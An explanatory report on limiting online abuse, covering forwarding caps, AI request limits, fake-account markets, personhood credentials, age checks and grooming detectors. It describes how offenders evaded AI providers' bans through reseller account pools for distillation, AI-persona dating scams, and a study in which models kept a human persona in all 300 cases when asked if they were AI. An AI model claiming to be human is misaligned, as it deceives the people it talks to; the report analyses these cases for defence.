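The limit applies to each person, but a message posted in a group reaches many people. Suppose each group has m members, a fraction s of them forward the message, and each forwarder sends it to k new groups. Each group then passes the message to m × s × k new groups. The message dies out if that number is below one and keeps spreading if it is above one.

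The next table uses invented forwarding rates for groups of 100 people.

| Share of members who forward | New groups with a five-chat limit | New groups with a one-chat limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 10 | 2 |

The one-chat limit stops the less popular message. The more popular one keeps spreading, but it takes 17 rounds of forwarding, instead of five, before a single round reaches 100,000 new groups. This assumes that everyone who forwards uses the full allowance once and that the groups don't overlap. Real groups do overlap, so the spread would slow sooner.

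The limit therefore works best on messages that few people want to share. But people may be especially inclined to share harmful messages. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2026), studied about 5.2 million messages from 5,953 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. About 3,500 people donated the data, which covered October 2023 to June 2024 and included many private groups.

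A professional fact-checker reviewed around 2,000 items that WhatsApp had labelled as forwarded many times and found 401 cases of misinformation, 116 of propaganda and 111 of hate speech. The researchers could see only a small fraction of the groups each message reached, so they estimated the rest by assuming messages spread like a branching tree.

Each group passed misinformation to an estimated 3.68 others on average, over 4.86 rounds. For harmless viral messages, the averages were 3.47 groups and 4.77 rounds. These small differences compound with each round. The formula for a tree that branches at these average rates gives roughly 770 groups for misinformation and 530 for harmless viral messages.

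The median group had 104 members, so only about four people in each group would need to forward a message to one new chat to produce that much spread. The one-chat rule applies to a very small share of traffic, since only about 74,000 of the messages had a forwarding count of five or more. It therefore probably inconveniences few people, unlike the email limits that Laurie and Clayton considered.

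Liu and colleagues describe how messages spread while the limits were in force. They didn't compare this with a period or place without limits, so the study can't show whether the limits kept harmful messages from spreading further.

*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily get around the forwarding limits. It also found that 59% of the duplicates that should have carried the "forwarded many times" label didn't have it.

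The one-chat rule depends on the label, and a video that someone saves and uploads again presumably counts as a new message without one. This also weakens the company's 70% figure, since some of the missing forwards may have continued as unlabelled copies.

Kansaon, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *From Fake News to Real Protests*, studied 13 million messages from 1,444 Brazilian political groups on the app between July 2022 and January 2023. They found coordinated accounts spreading news links, 26% of which led to misinformation sites, and organising protests and attacks against the election results. This study is also descriptive, but it shows that the limits didn't prevent coordinated campaigns.

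Only the 2019 simulation compares different limits under the same conditions, and only WhatsApp's own figures compare real behaviour before and after a change. Both suggest that the limits slow forwarding, but there is much less evidence that they reduce the resulting harm.

### Limits on requests to AI models

An AI provider's request limit restricts an offender only if generating the text or images is the slow or expensive part of the scheme.

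If a provider allowed each account 1,000 requests a day, the number of people an offender could target would depend on how many requests it took to target each one.

| Use of the model | Requests per target | Targets per account |
|---|---|---|
| One scam text for everyone | Almost none | No practical limit |
| Personalised phishing email | 3 | About 330 a day |
| Short sales scam | 10 | 100 a day |
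| False romance | 50 a day | 20 at a time |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a request limit would restrict automated conversations far more than spam that reuses one text. It would also do little against most of the propaganda operations OpenAI described, which had enough text but too few readers.

Real limits are much looser than 1,000 requests a day. Anthropic's cap of 4,000 requests a minute for its Start tier would in theory allow 115,200 false romances at once, each with 50 replies a day. The monthly spending quota of $500 would stop an offender long before that. At the earlier guess of $7.50 to $75 for a 60-day romance, it would pay for 13 to 133 victims at a time.

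Even the spending quota allows a large number of shorter scams. It would cover about 33,000 conversations at the 1.5 cents each that Squire paid, or 12,500 personalised emails at four cents each. That is more than the 9,900 emails that Heiding and colleagues estimated would pay for building a phishing tool, using their more optimistic click rate. These comparisons are rough because prices vary between models.

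A provider could set tighter limits, but many honest customers need a lot of requests. A programmer's AI agent may call a model many times during one task, and a company may use a model to answer thousands of customers. A limit strict enough to stop someone running 20 false romances would probably stop these users too.

As a compromise, providers can start new accounts on low limits and raise them as customers build up a record of legitimate use. Honest customers have to wait for higher limits, but each new account is less useful to an offender who expects to lose it soon. However, an offender can behave well for a while or buy an established account.

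These are calculations, not measurements of misuse. To measure the effect, a provider could apply different limits to similar groups of new accounts and compare the amount of confirmed fraud from each. It would also need to find out whether offenders gave up or moved to another service, because a fall in abuse on one platform could mean a rise on another.

### Open-weight models

Offenders can avoid a provider's limits by running an open-weight model themselves. The developer can't take back a copy that someone has already downloaded.

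In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. That lag could matter for an attack that requires the latest abilities, but it matters little for most of the harms discussed so far, because much older open-weight models were good enough in the phishing and persuasion experiments.

The availability of these models restricts what a provider's limit can achieve. Suppose a message costs one cent with a commercial model and three cents with an offender's own copy of an open-weight one. A strict limit on the commercial model then raises the offender's costs by at most two cents per message. That would stop a scheme that expects to earn two cents per message, but not the hypothetical fraud at the start of this section, which earns about $4.

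Running a model also takes some skill and either suitable hardware or a rented computer. Many people instead use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can set their own limits. These obstacles may deter casual offenders, such as a teenager who wants to make a fake picture of a classmate, unless somebody has already built an easy app for it. They are minor obstacles for an organised gang.

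Limits on sending messages are harder to avoid in this way. Someone with an excellent model on a home computer still needs email accounts, phone numbers or social media profiles to reach people. If a platform can keep each account below the break-even quota, it doesn't matter which model wrote the messages.

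## What do identity and age checks add?

How well a per-account quota limits volume depends on the price of another account. If each account costs *a* and can contact *Q* people, reaching *N* people costs *a* × *N*/*Q*. The invented spammer in the last section, limited to 100 contacts per account, could reach a million people with $1,000 worth of ten-cent accounts, or $50,000 worth if accounts were $5 each.

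Identity checks can raise the price of an account, which makes accounts scarce. They can also make a ban last, by letting a service recognise somebody it has already thrown out. Some make offenders traceable, so that police can find a name behind an account. Age checks keep children and adults apart. Few checks do all of this, and the table shows what some common ones do when they work as intended. (A personhood credential, explained below, proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who.)

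| Check | Makes accounts scarce | Makes bans last | Makes offenders traceable | Separates children and adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | A little | A little | Only if SIM cards are registered to people | No |
| Passport scan with selfie | If each person gets one account | If the service remembers who it banned | Yes | Yes |
| Personhood credential | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Age estimate from a face | No | No | No | Roughly |

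### What a fake account costs

Most large platforms send new users a code by text message. Companies with thousands of SIM cards sell a way around this check. The buyer registers with one of the company's phone numbers, and the company passes on the code.

Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, built an index of what these codes cost, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). It tracks daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* explains that the researchers identified 17 sellers and kept the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate the index from four of these at a time and hold the others in reserve. These are the average prices per verification, with the country figures covering the year to July 2025:

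| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Prices are low partly because a single SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and anything they earn from the rest is profit. A small platform that requires a phone number may therefore add only a few cents to an offender's costs, even where SIM cards are expensive.

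A working account can cost more than the advertised price because verification attempts sometimes fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a working account at the average American price of 26 cents would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and 29 cents from the second.

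Much of the gap comes from the kind of phone number the seller uses. Virtual numbers are cheap to buy in bulk, but they often carry data that identifies them as business numbers, and many platforms now reject them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks like anyone else's. So platforms can make fake accounts somewhat more expensive without any change in the law.

These prices matter a lot for spam. The hypothetical spammer needed 250 contacts to pay for a ten-cent account. At WhatsApp's average price, the spammer would need 2,550, and at Japan's, more than 12,000. A platform could then make spam unprofitable with a cap on contacts that few honest users would ever notice. But the hypothetical fraudster, who made $3.97 per contact, would recover even the Japanese price with the second message.

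Propaganda has no break-even point of this kind, but its accounts still cost money. Researchers uncovered a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to run automated conversations. At ten cents each, verifying them all would have cost $114.

Prices on some platforms also seem to rise before elections. The researchers looked at eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Verification prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no link with elections. A likely reason is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers. A foreign number would give the operator away, so anyone targeting a country has to buy local numbers, which pushes up their price. On Facebook, few readers will know if an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

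The price rises suggest extra demand, though they don't show who was buying or why. They were also too small to deter a government, at 11 cents for an average Telegram account and 15 cents for a WhatsApp one.

### Do SIM rules reduce abuse?

Min reports in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* that the study's researchers want governments to regulate SIM cards and enforce identity checks. Fake accounts cost the most in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and require photo ID. Dek thinks high prices probably limit malicious activity.

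That may be right, but the index measures prices and stock, not abuse. Japan differs from Britain in many ways besides its SIM rules, including how many people want fake local accounts. High prices in Japan also don't protect Japanese users from accounts registered elsewhere for eight cents. The rules should help most on apps that show a phone number, and much less on Facebook or X. X now labels accounts with their country of origin, which could make the rules more useful there, but many sellers offer ways to disguise the country.

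A change in the law would be better evidence than a comparison of countries. According to the University of Cambridge, Britain passed Europe's first law against SIM farms in April 2025. The law had not come into force when the university launched the index that December, so the published prices don't reflect its effect. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare British prices before and after the law takes effect, and check them against prices over the same period in countries that didn't change their laws. They would also need a separate measure of scams or fake accounts, since offenders might switch to foreign numbers.

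Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian phone numbers. This suggests that a law can shrink the supply of one country's numbers. But sellers operating from Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

### Proving that you are a person

A passport is much harder to get in bulk than a phone number, but showing one reveals far more than most websites need to know. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person.

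An issuer, such as a government, first checks that someone exists and that it hasn't already given them a credential. It might give one to everybody with a tax number. The check has to involve something offline, such as appearing in person or holding a physical document, because AI can't do that. The issuer keeps as little information as possible, and credentials expire or need renewing from time to time so that stolen ones stop working.

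When the person signs up for a dating site, for example, their phone proves that it holds a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site learns that one of the issuer's credential holders is signing up, but not which one.

The site also has to notice if the same person signs up again. In one common design, the phone combines a secret number in the credential with the site's name and computes a hash, the kind of scrambled value that hashcash uses. The same secret and site always produce the same hash, which serves as the person's pseudonym there, so the site can refuse a second sign-up and a banned person can't return under a new pseudonym. Another site's name produces an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't match their records, even with the issuer's help.

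A site could allow each person three accounts instead of one, for instance, and let them keep the accounts unlinked, though it might then struggle to ban all three at once.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. Suppose there are five issuers, and a platform allows one account per credential and 100 contacts per account. One person can then contact 500 people, so reaching a million takes the credentials of 2,000 people. If renting each person's full set cost $20, the total would be $40,000. The invented spammer, who earns $400 from a million contacts, would give up, but the invented fraudster, who would expect to make nearly $2,000 from each set, would pay.

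### Exclusion, rented credentials and powerful issuers

Some people would struggle to get a credential. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one. Adler and colleagues reply that sites could require credentials only for extra features and leave the basic service open to everyone. They add that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, and that a personhood credential might be easier to get than the alternatives. That depends on the issuer, and some people would still be worse off if a site hid unverified accounts or gave them less weight.

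Holders could also sell or rent their credentials. If a credential can open unlimited accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people sign up for accounts and hand them to bots. They propose limiting how many accounts each credential can open and requiring holders to prove from time to time that they still control it. Cancelling stolen credentials quickly would also make theft less worthwhile, but if replacements are too easy to get, people could collect several.

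Identity and age checks limit the number of accounts to the number of people who cooperate, but fraudsters already pay people to cooperate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps in which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. The rest belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did what the AI couldn't, so that users would believe the apps were genuine. People who will hold a video call for money would probably lend a credential for money too. A scam compound can also force its workers to use their own credentials, so a division with 300 staff could open 300 verified dating profiles.

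The objection about power is harder to answer. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create fake people for its own use. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers, so that nobody has to depend on one institution. But an offender can get another credential from each additional issuer, so adding issuers to protect against a bad one also loosens the limit.

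This is mostly untested at scale. World ID, the largest similar system, had six million sign-ups in July 2024. Adler and colleagues say they aren't endorsing World ID. Some of them worked at OpenAI, and Sam Altman co-founded both OpenAI and the company behind World ID.

### What AI companies ask for

In 2026, most checks at the big AI companies apply only to some users. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask for identification before someone can use certain products or models. The person needs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Anyone who fails keeps the access they already had.

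The one-per-person rule is stricter than OpenAI's original version. According to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, an ID could at first verify one organisation every 90 days. At that rate, one cooperative person could have verified about four organisations a year.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company also asks for a physical ID, and sometimes a live selfie, in "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine platform checks. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that when Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026, a spokesperson said the change would affect a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. The check would let them appeal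 instead of losing their accounts.

Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people from having to show a passport, but an offender who attracts no suspicion may never be checked.

People can also get past document checks. Adler and colleagues point out that AI can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Requiring a live selfie and a physical document makes this fraud harder, but probably not impossible.

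Even a perfect check establishes only who opened the account. Anthropic found a reseller sharing one account among more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, hackers stole a company's API key (the password that lets its software use a model). They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and tracing it would have led police to the company rather than the hackers.

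### What bans achieved in Poipet

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, gives more detail on the Poipet network, which OpenAI had banned earlier that year. Besides romance and investment fraud, the network ran gambling scams and posed as police officers collecting fines. It used ChatGPT to translate messages, invent personas and make images of forged documents, including passports. Its messages suggest that it dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

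The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, not with an identity check. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared information with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to come back. It didn't report whether they stopped defrauding people, moved to another model or returned.

OpenAI had already reported bans on at least four other scam networks that seemed to be in Cambodia. It found one, which offered fake jobs, after a tip from Meta (OpenAI, 2025), and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covered another later that year. Bans on some networks didn't stop others from trying, but nothing shows that the same people were behind them all, so these cases don't prove that banned scammers return. OpenAI has also reported what it called "recidivism" by a probably Russian influence operation, so at least some banned users come back.

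### Thousands of accounts to copy a model

The clearest evidence on replacement accounts comes from companies trying to copy Anthropic's models. They use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude and doesn't sell access in China. A single answer is almost useless for copying a model, so these companies need a huge number of them.

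In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. In response, Anthropic tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, whose sign-up routes the fraudsters had used most.

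That didn't stop large-scale copying. Lawfare reported Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The periods differ, and Anthropic may have identified more of the traffic later, so the two totals don't show how fast the copying grew.

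Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000, set up with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections that hid where the requests came from. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The operators had prepared for bans, so banning even thousands of accounts at once only interrupted them.

At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly three million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. A rate limit of 4,000 requests a minute, like the one on Anthropic's Start tier, wouldn't have restricted them, because it would let a single account send 850 requests in 13 seconds.

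A strict limit of one account per person would have been a much bigger obstacle, because the operators would have needed about 3,500 real people. A company of Alibaba's size could find that many among its own staff, but the effort would be hard to keep secret, and the company would need thousands more people after a ban. Operators could still use stolen accounts and API keys. These figures all come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute but is the only party that can see the accounts.

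The dating-app studio used the same kind of resold, constantly changing accounts. In two weeks of April 2026, its AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 each. Anthropic banned what it called a fleet of throwaway organisations. Because the studio needed so much access, making accounts harder to get would have helped potential victims of deception as well as the AI company.

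### Why a first-time offender passes

An identity check can't reveal what somebody intends to do. A man who plans to groom a child can show a valid passport, and if nobody has reported him before, there is no ban to enforce. He needs only one account, so making extra accounts harder to get doesn't affect him either.

A lasting ban can protect later victims. Suppose a platform detects one offence in five, and an offender continues until the platform catches him. With a permanent ban, he would harm five people on average. If he could open a new account after each ban, he would harm another five, on average, with each account. Better detection would lower the average, but never below one, because the platform can't ban him for an offence he hasn't yet committed.

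Adler and colleagues accept this limit. Their example is someone who hands their only verified dating profile to an AI and tells it to deceive people. They correctly argue that one profile will deceive fewer people than many would, but that doesn't help the person it does deceive. They also note that a personhood credential can't show whether someone making a digital likeness is using their own face or another person's, although the threat of a permanent ban might deter some people.

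Being traceable may also deter people, especially those who act only because they feel anonymous. But many sextortion victims already know the offender in person, and a classmate who makes a fake nude may be easy to identify without a check. A "verified" badge could make things worse if victims take it as a sign that someone is safe.

Checks should do more against offenders who target many individuals. The hundreds of accounts that targeted 270,000 children on one livestreaming platform would have been harder to replace if each had needed a different person's documents.

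### How accurate are age checks?

Age checks are meant to protect children without first identifying offenders. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) links their spread to new laws. Britain requires "highly effective" checks on some services and can fine companies up to 10% of their global revenue. More than 25 American states have age-verification rules.

ChatGPT has estimated its users' ages since January 2026. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, the system uses the account's age, when the person is active, how they use the service and the age they gave. If it estimates that someone is probably under 18, ChatGPT blocks potentially harmful content without telling them. An adult can remove the restrictions with a live selfie, an ID or both. Huxiu says OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult.

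Wallstreetcn gives no error rates, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose 5% of 800 million users are under 18, and the system correctly flags 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It would restrict 36 million children and miss four million. It would also restrict 38 million adults, just over half of everyone it flagged. Some of those adults would accept the restrictions or switch to another chatbot rather than upload a passport.

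Estimating age from a face has similar problems. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found an average error of about three years on visa photos. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in either direction, about 30% of 14-year-olds would pass as 16 or over. A service could reduce that share to about 10% by requiring further checks for anyone who looks under 19, but about 70% of 17-year-olds would then need another check. These figures are rough because accuracy varies between programs and a selfie in a dark bedroom is harder to judge than a visa photo.

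Australia has gone furthest, requiring large social media platforms since December 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. In January 2026, its online safety regulator said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many children must have had more than one. The rule clearly made companies act, but the count doesn't show how many children opened new accounts, borrowed a parent's or moved to other services, and it doesn't measure grooming, extortion or distress.

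The law exempts services that are mainly for messaging or games. Much grooming takes place on those services, so a child who leaves Instagram for a game's chat may be no safer.

On services that children can still use, an age check may help more if it changes who can contact them by default. It then has to catch adults who pretend to be children as well as children who pretend to be adults. An age estimate that is off by three years might spot a 40-year-old posing as 13, but it could easily miss a 19-year-old posing as 16. Many sextortion offenders are under 18, and even an accurate check would class them as children, like their victims.

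## What can monitoring individual conversations catch?

Monitoring individual conversations relies on what people write, so it could catch people whom identity and age checks can miss, such as a groomer with a valid passport and no record, or a 17-year-old who is blackmailing a classmate. But the danger has to show in the text while there is still time to act, and somebody has to deal with the false alarms.

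### From one message to a whole conversation

A typical system scores each new message, then scores the conversation so far, and acts if the score passes a threshold. An AI provider can make its model refuse a request or steer the user towards help. A messaging platform can warn the recipient, alert a moderator or end the chat. A mistaken warning does little damage, so warnings can have a lower threshold than bans or reports to the police.

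Scoring the whole conversation matters because messages that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. On a gaming platform, "How old are you?", "Is your mum home?" and "Do you have Snapchat?" are each ordinary questions, but a stranger who asks a child all three within ten minutes is more worrying.

Romance-baiting is an extreme case because most of it looks like friendship. Gressel and colleagues, whose AI agent kept up false friendships for a week, also tested whether common filters would detect these conversations. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 messages a day. The dialogues included flattery, invented hardships and hints of wealth, but ended before the stage where the scammer takes the victim's money.

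The researchers ran each message separately through filters from Meta (Llama Guard 3), OpenAI (its Moderation API) and Google (Perspective). They counted a dialogue as flagged if any of its messages set off the filter, and tested other kinds of dialogue the same way for comparison.

| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
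| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers inspected the flagged romance dialogues and found that every flag was a mistake. For example, OpenAI's filter had classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore put the detection rate at 0.0% for all the filters.

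A moderator who opened one of these dialogues because of a mistaken flag might still have recognised the scam. But a dialogue of 210 to 350 messages gives a filter many chances to flag a message by mistake, and flagging 18.8% of dialogues works out to only about one flag per 1,300 messages.

OpenAI's filter and Perspective look mainly for abusive language, while Llama Guard did well on scams that involved threats or suspicious payments. The test shows that these filters miss romance-baiting when they check one message at a time. It didn't include newer filters, detectors built for romance scams or any system that reads the whole week's messages at once. A system that looked for fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money might do much better, and Gressel and colleagues recommend developing one.

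Asking the other person whether they were an AI didn't help either. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona, then asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each. In all 300 cases, the model stayed in the human persona.

### How early can software detect grooming?

Researchers can rarely use real grooming chats, because the victims are children and many countries restrict possession of the logs. Most studies use chats from Perverted Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children online. *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming* (Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed dozens of studies, nearly all of which used these decoy chats or PAN12, a dataset that takes its grooming examples from the same source.

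The most accurate method in the review averaged 92%, but accuracy is a poor measure when grooming is rare. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) reports that only 2.58% of the excerpts in PAN12 come from grooming chats, so a program that never flagged anything would be 97.4% accurate. Recall (the share of grooming chats a detector flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct) are more useful measures.

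Vogt and colleagues built a detector that checks a conversation for grooming after each new message, reading up to 50 of the most recent messages. It raises an alarm once about half of its last ten results are positive, so a single odd passage doesn't trigger it.

They also measured how well the underlying classifier worked when it had seen only part of an excerpt. The table gives results for their largest model. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

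| Share of the excerpt seen | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.98 |

Increasing the excerpt from a tenth of the text to a fifth improved the score more than adding the second half did. But an excerpt can come from anywhere in a chat, so these figures don't show how soon a detector would notice a new groomer.

The researchers ran the full detector on complete grooming chats. Their fastest version flagged a chat after a median of 18 messages, while the median chat had 1,055. At one message every 15 seconds, 18 messages would take four and a half minutes, a tenth of the 45-minute average that Crisp found on gaming platforms. A Norwegian thesis, *Early cyber-grooming detection*, reports an average of only 10.1 messages.

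A detector can also be fast because it raises alarms too readily. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tested the approach of Vogt and colleagues and found that nearly half of its alarms in grooming chats came at messages unrelated to grooming. Another 29% came while the two people were exchanging personal details, as they might in any chat.

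An and colleagues trained a new detector on chats with every message labeled, and rewarded it for quick, well-timed alarms. About 85% of its alarms came when the groomer was introducing sexual topics or trying to arrange a meeting. An alarm during the exchange of personal details could still help a child, but it would be weak evidence for accusing anyone.

### Do results from decoy chats apply to real children?

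Decoys may not write like children, and groomers may treat them differently. Vogt and colleagues cite research that found decoy chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion seen in real cases. Their own data came from 2012 or earlier and contained no emojis.

*A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) tested models on chats with real victims, undercover police and decoys. The models read four messages at a time and rated the grooming risk as moderate, significant or severe. One model scored an F1 of 0.68 on real victims' chats, 0.70 on police chats and 0.59 on decoy chats. Misspellings, abbreviations and coded language caused many of the errors.

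Chats with real children therefore weren't harder to rate than chats with decoys. But the researchers trained a separate model for each group, so this doesn't show how well a detector trained on decoy chats would work on chats with real children. Every chat also involved a groomer, so the study didn't test whether the models could distinguish grooming from ordinary conversation.

Another approach is to train detectors on other kinds of manipulation, because grooming data is scarce. *Luring as a Proxy* (Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach, 2026) tested such models on 500 decoy chats and 500 ordinary conversations. A model trained on threatening language was 99% accurate with the most favourable way of combining results.

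That figure may reflect the test data more than an ability to detect grooming. In the same test, a model trained on computer-generated persuasive dialogues was only 2% accurate, so it had separated the decoy chats from the ordinary conversations almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. The two sets probably differ in obvious ways, such as spelling and style, which may not distinguish a real groomer from a real teenager.

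A better test, which none of these studies tried, would be to train a detector on decoy chats and then run it unchanged on real grooming chats and on real conversations between children.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, or about one in 112.

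The next table varies the false-alarm rate and assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag.

| Harmless conversations flagged | Total flags per million conversations | Correct flags | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 1 in 112 | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 1 in 12 | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 190 | 1 in 2 | 16 hours |

Catching more of the harmful conversations barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the detector caught all 100 of them and still flagged 1% of the rest, one flag in 101 would be correct.

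An and colleagues' results show the same effect. Their test had 69 grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary ones. If any alarm in a grooming chat counts as correct, their new detector had a precision of 54.8%, compared with 21.5% for the best earlier one. On a stricter measure, which also requires the alarm to come at a risky message, the figures were 47.5% and 4.7%. With only ten ordinary chats for each grooming chat, the new detector, unchanged, reached 81.9% precision on the stricter measure.

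The new detector's precision of 54.8% in that test implies that it flagged about 0.5% of ordinary chats. If only one chat in 10,000 involved grooming, about one flag in 50 would be correct.

The real figure could be worse, because the ordinary chats were excerpts averaging 36 messages, while the grooming chats averaged 2,050. A detector that runs continuously has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer chat. If each 36-message stretch carried an independent 0.5% risk of a false alarm, an ordinary chat of 2,050 messages would have about a one-in-four chance of triggering at least one.

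Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but perhaps not enough of them. In the example with 10,089 flags, the police would get reports on 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones if nobody reviewed the flags. Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss 99% of the harmless conversations and confirm 90% of the harmful ones. They would then pass 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones to the police, so more than half of the reports would still be mistakes.

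Reviewers also can't correct for what the software misses. Cook, Zilka and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation*, trained software to recognise 11 tactics in messages that groomers had sent to decoys. The software did worse than forensic psychologists. When an expert checked its results, precision rose to about the experts' level, but recall didn't. Having people read every message would take too long, since labelling 6,771 messages by hand took more than 600 hours.

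Checking only higher-risk conversations can make a detector's flags more reliable. If a platform checked only conversations between children and adult strangers, and one in 200 of those were harmful, about 31% of the original detector's flags would be correct. The age checks discussed earlier could help identify these conversations, although the platform would miss offenders who successfully posed as children.

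### Roblox's Sentinel

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has run a grooming detector called Sentinel since late 2024. According to Roblox (2025), Sentinel turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures which of two collections of examples it is closer to. One collection comes from users with long, clean records, and the other contains about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators found child endangerment.

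A question like "Where are you from?" resembles messages in the harmful collection, but it takes a continuing pattern of such questions to alert a person.

Sentinel measures the skewness of a user's scores, meaning whether a few are far above the rest, because a groomer can hide a few dangerous messages among many friendly ones. The average alone can miss them. Suppose one user sends 97 messages that score 0.1 and three that score 0.9, while another sends 100 that all score close to 0.124. Both average about 0.124, but only the first user's scores are strongly skewed. Sentinel also corrects for volume, so that users don't look dangerous just because they chat a lot.

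Trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, investigate the users that Sentinel flags. Roblox says the system helped it send about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and accounted for 35% of the cases the company detected in that period. It said it had caught many of those cases before anyone could report the abuse.

At 6.1 billion chat messages a day, 1,200 reports in six months is about one for every 900 million messages. Roblox gave no false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how many users the analysts investigated for each report. The 35% figure also leaves out cases that nobody detected. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) reported that Roblox was facing lawsuits accusing it of failing to protect children when it made Sentinel available to other companies.

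In April 2026, S&P Global reported Roblox's claim that its algorithms, rather than user complaints, had prompted 75% of its reports to NCMEC. That figure covers all of Roblox's algorithms, so it doesn't show that Sentinel's share had doubled.

A correct report may still be of little use to the police. Roblox (2026) told US Senator Chuck Grassley that, after feedback from NCMEC, it had started stating in its reports whether an account's phone number was verified. It had also started including port numbers, which help police trace a user through an internet provider. In a further letter, Roblox said it was training its moderators on examples that NCMEC had singled out.

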